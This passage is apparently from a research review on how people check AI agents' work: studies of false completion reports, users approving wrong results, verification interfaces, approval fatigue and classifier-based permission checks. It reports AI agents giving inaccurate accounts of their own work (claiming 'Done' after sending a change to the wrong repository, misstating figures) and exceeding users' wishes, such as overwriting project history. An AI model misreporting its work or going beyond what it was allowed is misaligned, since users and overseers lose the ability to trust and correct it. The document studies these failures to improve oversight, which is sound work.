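Yang and colleagues studied reports from ordinary use, starting with conversations in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. An agent may back down even when it was right, so the researchers also checked each claim against the record of the work. They sorted 339 claims into four types and eleven subtypes.

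| Type and share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Part of the work is missing (110); it fails under a condition it should handle (71); an intermediate step serves as proof that the whole thing works (56) | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | A wrong quantity (11); an action that did not happen as described (13); a check result that the record does not support (21) | The agent reported 14 open tasks when there were ten |
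| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | A guess about a cause, stated as fact (25); a wrong rule about how a tool behaves (17) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | The wrong source (3), the wrong object (13) or the wrong version (12) | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one |

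The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to two types. In the supplier task, the agent could make similar mistakes, such as saying that it had compared full costs when delivery costs were missing, or attaching last year's price list from the right supplier.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The 225 tests had passed, and the old version was healthy. A user who glanced at the evidence would have seen that it was genuine and might therefore have accepted a false claim.

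The researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of a separate sample of 435 reports, and two or more in 23 per cent. The true share may be higher, because they didn't count claims they could neither confirm nor refute from the records. The reports come from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may be different.

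After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raise the averages. In these cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages, compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions, though failing software may have annoyed them as much as the report did.

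Software can catch many false claims before the user reads them. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. The same model, when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. The researchers also produced the test's labels, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. Such a detector can find that an agent never opened supplier C's quote, but not that the quote is out of date.

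In a much larger analysis, Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58 per cent of them involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. This is a share of the problems, not of the sessions. The share was 26.66 per cent for command-line agents and 20.36 per cent for agents inside a code editor. The two studies overlap because Yang and colleagues classified cases drawn from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified.

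Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of problems fell while the share involving inaccurate reports rose. The rise is hard to interpret because it was not statistically significant in either editors or command lines when Tang and colleagues analysed them separately. Part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions.

The figures include only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49 per cent needed explicit pushback from the developer, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99 per cent. A user who accepts a wrong report can't expect the agent to correct it later.

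### Satisfied users with wrong results

Li and colleagues tested how much a user's satisfaction changes when the user sees more. They had nine models carry out 74 web tasks, such as finding information, ordering food or sending an email, for 44 users, all played by GPT-5.6-terra. For each user, GPT-5.6-terra received a profile, for example of a retired person with little money and plenty of time, and wrote the request in that person's words. The agent saw only the conversation.

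At delivery, the simulated user saw the agent's final answer and the open browser tabs, and judged whether the agent had done the task. If the task involved an action, such as placing an order, the simulated user judged again after seeing what had changed on the website. In 800 runs, the action had failed according to an automatic check of the site. The simulated user judged the task done in 56 per cent of these runs at delivery, and in 27 per cent after seeing the state of the site. The average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5.

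In some of these failures, the agent had correctly stopped when the user asked it to. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before anything went out. The agent drafted the offer and stopped. The user gave it 5 out of 5, but the automatic check recorded a failure because the offer had not been sent. Li and colleagues examined 343 failed actions where the same model had done better with the original wording of the task. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped at the user's request. Of the other 205, the simulated user judged 46 per cent done at delivery and 27 per cent after seeing the site. The gap remains but is smaller than in the full set of 800.

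Misleading reports probably account for some of it. The agent's final reply misreported the outcome in 75 of the 205 runs, and the simulated user judged 55 per cent of those runs done, compared with 41 per cent of the runs where the reply was accurate.

Users can also be dissatisfied with correct work. When the agent met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave the top rating in only 62.7 per cent of runs, and 3 or lower in 25.9 per cent. So a rating at delivery is a weak sign of success. A randomly chosen successful action has a better rating than a randomly chosen failed one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This rises to 76 per cent after the users have seen the site. An agent that has placed an order should therefore show the supplier's confirmation page before it asks whether the user is satisfied.

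*FinCosmos* (2026), a test of agents on financial work, shows a wider gap. Cao, Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play an investor who had a trading strategy in mind and revealed details only when the agent asked. The agent had to find market data on the web, test the strategy on past prices and deliver the results. Four coding agents and a model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for 150 sessions in total.

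The simulated investor approved 35 sessions, and all 35 failed at least one automated check. In 29, the agent had not delivered the list of trades or the prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns it reported. In 15, it had used data from after the agreed cutoff date or made trades before the signal for them. In 15, including some of the same sessions, it had tested a strategy other than the investor's.

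One satisfied investor had wanted to buy shares that had recently fallen, hoping they would recover, but the agent had ranked shares by how much they had recently risen. It also reported that the portfolio's largest fall was 18.96 per cent, when its own data showed a fall of 21.91 per cent, above the investor's 20 per cent limit.

All 35 sessions failed, partly because the test was strict. Two of the checks failed in almost every session, and without them two sessions would have passed. The agents also had only 300 seconds per turn and reached that limit in 70 per cent of turns. But 33 of the 35 sessions failed on the missing data, the dates or the strategy, which an investor would have good reason to care about.

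Before closing a session, the simulated investor had to cite a message or file for each goal. One goal was that the reported figures could be traced to dated trades and prices, but the investor still signed off on the 29 sessions without trades or prices. Requiring a citation for each goal does not ensure that anyone has checked whether the cited message or file shows that the goal was met.

Language models played the users in both studies, which limits what we can learn about people from the percentages. In the study by Li and colleagues, two human raters matched the simulated users' scores exactly in only about 37 per cent of cases, although they were within one point in nearly 80 per cent. Those raters were judging on someone else's behalf, so they are an imperfect standard too. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users were wordier, more polite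 and more complete in their first requests. In FinCosmos, two finance experts found a serious error by the simulated investor in only 3 of 60 sessions, but they were checking whether it kept to its role, not whether a real investor would have been satisfied. Someone with their own money at stake might have asked for the list of trades, or might have trusted a professional-looking report.

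## How well people check a result before accepting it

In three other sets of experiments, people rather than language models judged whether the results of an agent's finished tasks were right. The studies are small, with 12 to 20 participants each. Participants knew they were supposed to check, but they still accepted about 30 to 70 per cent of the wrong results in the studies that measured this, depending on the study and on what was on the screen.

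### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI. Each participant had the agent do three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart, save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could step in while the agent worked and try again.

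Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

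In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

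A single bad value among dozens of steps can ruin a result like this. The trace gave participants a lot of information, but nine of the twelve complained that it was wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust the answer anyway.

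### A sensible plan with a wrong answer

A shorter summary might make such errors easier to spot. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs they had prepared by hand in a second study with 12 people. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. Participants saw a finished task and its answer, and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given.

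| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with phrases that open screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | A checklist of what must be true of the answer, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

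Each design had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The times include thinking aloud.

When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A reasonable-looking process is persuasive because people can judge a plan from what they already know, but have to look things up to judge how the agent carried it out. Suppose a flowchart shows the manager of the mail-order firm that the agent collected three quotes, added delivery charges and compared the totals. The manager would have taken the same steps, but the chart would look the same even if the agent had misread a $1,400 quote as $1,200.

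A bad plan can still help people catch a wrong answer. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. But a good plan helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if wrong answers usually come from bad plans. This isn't the case for agents that write sensible plans and then get a detail wrong.

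Supporting evidence also led some participants to accept wrong answers. They could see a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, but they had not always opened all the screenshots or read them closely.

The specification probably did better because it gave people definite claims to disagree with. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. But they went back to the full trace eight times with this design, versus four with the flowchart and two with the citations. One complained that the context was "very torn apart". The original trace ranked first on average when eight participants rated how well it and the designs would help them check, but last when all twelve ranked them by preference.

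### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked it to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

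The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary. It includes a slight downward correction because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. The researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation across the two groups, about 1.34, gives a standardized difference of 0.88, or about 0.85 after correcting for small samples.

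| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, all three estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero for both accuracy and time. For confidence it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The gain in speed also applies only to errors that participants found, and across all tasks they were only about 12 seconds faster.

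The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 11 of 24 with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came only from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. False final reports are common, so an interface that summarises the agent's claims will repeat many false ones in a more convincing form. It would be safer to reserve the tick for requirements that something other than the agent has checked.

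Participants also tended to check things that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A manager who adds up the agent's figures and gets the same total may feel they have checked the comparison when they have checked only the addition.

### Checking has to cost less than doing the task again

Suppose the manager needs 20 minutes to compare the three suppliers by hand and 3 minutes to instruct the agent. If the manager can only check the result by repeating the comparison, delegating takes 23 minutes, which is longer than doing the work without the agent. If a check takes 4 minutes, delegating saves 13. A manager whose only option is the 20-minute check has good reason to skip it, at least if the agent is usually right.

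*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this account of overreliance. People engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or more was at stake. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who conclude that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, an agent that recommends supplier B would meet this standard by linking to the line in B's quote that states the price, but not by just writing a paragraph on why B is best.

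Checking a result takes time and, as Jarmak points out, may also require rare expertise, access to a restricted system, or another person's cooperation. For example, someone who packs boxes every day can judge quickly whether single-wall boxes are strong enough for the firm's goods, while the manager may have to order a sample or ask someone.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) aims to make checking easier by reducing how much people have to read. In 96 runs of web agents, an agent took about 12 steps and visited five pages per task, but only 25 per cent of the steps and 42 per cent of the pages mattered for tracing or verifying the answer. The rest included loading homepages, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

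The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages, then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and the parts that matter highlighted in red. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park. The user sees the wrong town highlighted in the search box and can correct it there. The student filter and price sorting stay in place, so correcting the answer takes seconds.

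Fourteen people from a research university tested HANSEL on eight tasks, half of which the agent had answered wrongly. Participants alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat interface with links to the agent's sources, and could consult the full trace in both. They had five minutes to submit an answer, either the agent's or their own.

When participants submitted a correct answer, they took less time with HANSEL (130 seconds on average) than with the ordinary interface (168 seconds), and reported less effort. With the ordinary interface, they spent some of that time redoing the agent's work. One participant kept returning to the trace to copy the agent's sorting and filtering steps in a browser, and in nearly a quarter of the correctly answered tasks, participants went straight to the browser and did the task themselves. With HANSEL, participants finished half of the correctly answered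 tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary interface.

HANSEL did not clearly make people more accurate. They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 tasks (82.1 per cent) with it and 42 of 56 (75.0 per cent) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others only made sure that the agent had taken the expected actions, and so were again judging the process.

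Selecting evidence can also leave out relevant pages. HANSEL found 86 per cent of the pages that the researchers considered relevant, so it missed about one in seven. A selection from an agent's history also can't include pages the agent never opened. If a fourth supplier sells the same boxes for $900, the manager won't find it by checking the three quotes that the software highlights. A participant in the study of the three designs complained that people can validate an answer only along the path the agent took.

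### Seeing how the steps fit together

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Trace2Flow, a program that turns the record of a finished task into a diagram with a box for each step and lines for the data that passes between steps. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly watched recorded runs and judged whether the agent had completed each task successfully. In every session they had the original request, the finished output and a chat log with a progress checklist. In some sessions they also had a graph. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

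Every run contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how often the graph leads people to reject good work. But participants with the graph remembered more of the agent's steps and answered more questions about the process correctly, so they probably learned something from the graph.

How much the graph helped depended on the error:

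| Task | Error | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles by topic | The relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books in a spreadsheet | The separate list of non-fiction was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
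| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The errors with the articles and books appeared in the graph as a wrong connection and a missing branch. For the applicants, the graph correctly showed that the agent had checked the location, but a participant had to recognise that the place didn't exist. In the supplier task, a graph could show that the agent never fetched the delivery charges, but not that it misread a price.

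The duplicate reviews were hard to detect from the output, because nothing in a list of plausible reviews shows that the agent skipped a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) discusses a more extreme case, an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only what its program displayed. The agent never completed the full task. Many different faults in the code could produce the same display, so the feedback didn't lead the agent to the cause. Once people could also see the code, the agent made progress again.

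Access to the process isn't enough for people to judge a result correctly. Wu and colleagues recorded what participants looked at before they decided. Those who inspected only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the task had worked. The two participants who relied on the graph alone were both wrong. Those who looked at both the output and the graph but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who compared sources, such as the original request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have compared sources and might have done better anyway. But comparing probably helps, since most of these errors were mismatches between two things.

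Participants then did a related task, such as screening the same applicants for a different job. Some wrote a new request with the old one in front of them, while others edited the graph and ran it again. They succeeded in 13 of 23 sessions with a request and 17 of 23 with the graph, but the difference was not significant. Sessions with the graph took slightly longer on average, at 6 minutes 12 seconds compared with 5 minutes 24 seconds.

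Nine participants preferred to edit the graph, six the old request, and five said it depended, mostly on the size of the change. Adding one step was easier in the graph, while rebuilding most of the process was easier in words. Five of the six who preferred editing the request would not have wanted to write one from scratch. Reuse also makes the earlier check more important, because if a user saves the process for adding reviews without noticing the missing filter, the next run can add duplicates too.

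### Why the standard changes during the check

Outside experiments where a result is either right or wrong, people often decide what they want only when they see what they can have. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and asked for a different format after seeing the finished file. When a restaurant's website failed, one participant changed the task to comparing several vendors.

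Someone who has never seen the menu can't put everything they want into the instruction. Users may also discover a question only when they see the result. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one would have used the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. No single number would have satisfied all three, and none of them could have stated a preference before learning that prices varied.

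People also lower their standards to fit what they receive, like the participant who decided that five of the six tuna recipes would do. This can be sensible, since a sixth recipe may not be worth another ten minutes. But the manager who accepts a comparison without delivery charges may have decided that the charges don't matter or may have forgotten about them, and nobody can tell which from the approval alone.

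Some participants in the third study disagreed with the assumptions on the screen and would have changed them if the task had been their own. A user may therefore accept a result as correct given the agent's assumptions even if it isn't what they want.

### What a yes is evidence of

A record that a manager accepted a recommendation is weak evidence on its own that the recommendation was right. Ding and colleagues make this point about scientists who sign off on the work of AI research agents. If the record contains only the decision, a reader can't tell whether the person checked the result carefully or approved it without checking.

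To work out how much an acceptance should raise our confidence, we need to know how often the person accepts right results and how often they accept wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the share of results that are right to begin with. Let r be that share, a the proportion of right results that the person accepts, and b the proportion of wrong results that the person accepts. Then

**chance that an accepted result is right = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)**

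The fraction is the share of all results that are right and accepted, divided by the share of all results that the person accepts, right or wrong.

The HANSEL experiment can be used to estimate a, the rate at which people accept correct results, and b, the rate at which they accept wrong ones. When the agent was right, participants submitted the right answer in 89.3 per cent of tasks with the ordinary interface and 96.4 per cent with HANSEL, and these figures can stand for a. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 60.7 per cent of tasks with the ordinary interface and 67.9 per cent with HANSEL. If every other submission counts as accepting the agent's answer, b is 39.3 per cent with the ordinary interface and 32.1 per cent with HANSEL. This may overstate b, because some participants may have spotted the error and then submitted a wrong answer of their own.

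Suppose that 70 per cent of the agent's results are right. For 1,000 results, the calculation is:

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 700 × 0.893 = 625 | 700 × 0.964 = 675 |
| Wrong results accepted | 300 × 0.393 = 118 | 300 × 0.321 = 96 |
| Share of accepted results that are right | 625 / 743 = 84% | 675 / 771 = 88% |

Three in ten results are wrong before anyone checks them. Among the results people accept, about one in six is wrong with the ordinary interface and one in eight with HANSEL.

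Acceptance is stronger evidence that a result is right when people are much more likely to accept right results than wrong ones. Participants were 2.3 times as likely to accept a right result as a wrong one with the ordinary interface, and 3.0 times as likely with HANSEL. A manager who accepts everything is equally likely to accept right and wrong results, so the chance that an accepted result is right stays at 70 per cent.

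The quality of the agent matters even more than the interface:

| Share of all results that are right | Accepted results that are right, ordinary interface | Accepted results that are right, HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 95% | 98% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues used runs from agents that had solved only about 40 per cent of the tasks in the original tests. At that success rate, a third or more of the accepted results would be wrong. With an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time, almost all accepted results are right, but mainly because the agent makes few mistakes.

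A rejection can be more informative than an acceptance. If 70 per cent of results are right, a result that someone rejects with the ordinary interface has a 71 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 30 per cent for results overall. With HANSEL the chance is 89 per cent, but that figure depends on a single case in which a participant did not submit the agent's right answer.

Each rate comes from only 28 submissions, so the gap between 84 and 88 per cent is fragile. If participants had accepted two more wrong answers with HANSEL, its figure would have been 85 per cent. Treating every wrong submission as an acceptance probably makes the approvals look less reliable than they were. But participants probably checked more than people at work do, because a researcher was watching and had asked them to submit correct answers, while people at work may have stopped paying attention after many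 similar requests.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues needs no such simplification, because participants said directly whether the agent's answer was correct. Putting its rates into the same formula, again with 70 per cent of results right, gives 82 per cent for the ordinary trace and 84 per cent for the new interface. The two experiments gave similar figures even though they used different participants and displays.

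A firm can also measure the reliability of its approvals directly, by carefully redoing the comparisons for a random sample of the recommendations the manager accepted over the past year. The share of those recommendations that turn out to be right is the number the formula estimates. Redoing a comparison takes more work than the manager's original check, but the firm has to do it only for the sample.

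## Why people approve without looking, and what helps

People who work with agents all day answer many more requests than the participants in these experiments did, usually while trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

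### How approving becomes a habit

Agents can generate approval requests quickly. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each message from a Claude Code user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Many of these actions don't need approval, but if three in ten do, a developer who sends 40 messages in a day has to answer about 120 requests.

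People approved requests without reading them long before there were AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research in which few users paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people accepted consent notices by habit if they looked like familiar boilerplate. An agent's request may also leave out the information someone needs to judge the action. For example, an order form addressed to a supplier looks the same whether or not the agent compared delivery charges.

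Most requests are also harmless. Suppose the manager approves 20 orders a day and one in 200 is wrong. The manager will see a wrong order about once every two working weeks, and in between, checking will seem to achieve nothing. A more reliable agent can therefore make its approver worse at catching errors. Wu and colleagues cite Bainbridge, who studied automation and observed that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures.

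Approvers have other work that takes their attention. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks agreed more often, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

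Sometimes users can't tell what a request will do even if they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

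Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

Suppose two managers each receive 100 orders, of which seven are wrong. One reads every order and rejects the seven wrong ones. The other rejects seven at random and catches, on average, only about 0.5 of the wrong ones. Both approve 93 per cent of their orders, so someone has to know which orders were wrong to tell the managers apart.

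Anthropic reports an experiment that meets this condition. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

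The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the decline. But even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. In the earlier calculation, asking about a $400 order stopped being worthwhile at a detection rate of one in ten, which is close to the testers' rate.

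Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and are easier to read. They may also need changing more often than commands, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent.

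In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The newsletter Resilient Cyber agrees, and argues that the 93 per cent figure shows that approving each action fits poorly with how people work, not that users are irresponsible.

The data also fit other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input from them. New users had less reason to interrupt because, at the time, the product required them by default to approve each action.

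Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to danger. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. More interruptions therefore show that users are involved, but not that they catch the actions an approval gate is meant to stop.

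Watching also works only if users notice the problem in time. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents can fail the people who delegate to them. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. These are perceptions rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that watching may be least effective against the most severe failures. Users also need enough time to intervene. The manager can stop a supplier comparison halfway through, but a purchase order goes out in a second.

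### What 203 developers say they do

The survey by Wu and colleagues is the broadest account of these habits from developers themselves. In August and September 2026, it drew 492 submissions through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 91 through Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid study participants. The researchers removed 122 submissions for reasons such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks, 251 because they were finished too quickly, and seven after manual review. The remaining 203 developers were mostly in the United States.

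With so many exclusions, the screening may have removed some genuine answers and kept some fraudulent ones. The main estimates were in the same direction in both recruitment channels, so they are less likely to have come from one bad source.

Of the 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36 per cent. Careful code reviewers did little better than the rest, as the earlier figures of 61 and 67 per cent showed. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so they weren't making up for the extra autonomy with closer checks before approval.

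Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who rely heavily on agents see more incidents, or they watch the agent's output instead of reading prompts. The survey doesn't establish why, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about incidents would be enough to make them review more closely.

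Reading everything more carefully isn't realistic for most of these developers, 69 per cent of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Only 20 per cent logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would have trouble finding out later what they had let through.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the comparisons between groups come from a single point in time, so they don't show that one habit causes another. The researchers also didn't ask about lists of pre-approved actions, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible.

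### Fewer and clearer requests

The simplest remedy is to stop asking people to approve actions that rarely matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Someone has to write and maintain these lists, which takes a lot of work if the categories are very narrow, but broad categories can block safe actions.

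Users who write the lists themselves often allow too much. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Other users turn the prompts off altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports on file incidents, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

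The remaining requests should show what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that agents often preview file edits in detail, but most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues suggest previewing the files and resources an action will change, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can recover from it. Previews take work to build and time to read. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that they lead to better decisions, but this should be tested, because a clearer interface in the earlier experiment made people more confident about errors they had missed.

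### Letting software answer the routine requests

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead. A language model judges most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

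In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

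The classifier did far better than people in the experiment with planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding their hurried approval to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

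Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

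The main drawback is that nobody looks at the actions the classifier wrongly allows. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Resilient Cyber argues for combining classifiers with fixed limits, such as a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can reach. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to configure it for each new tool, and a mistake in the configuration may give the agent access it shouldn't have.

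### Predicting what the user would say

Software can also try to learn each person's preferences. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in imagined situations. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier decisions and background, and from the decisions of similar people.

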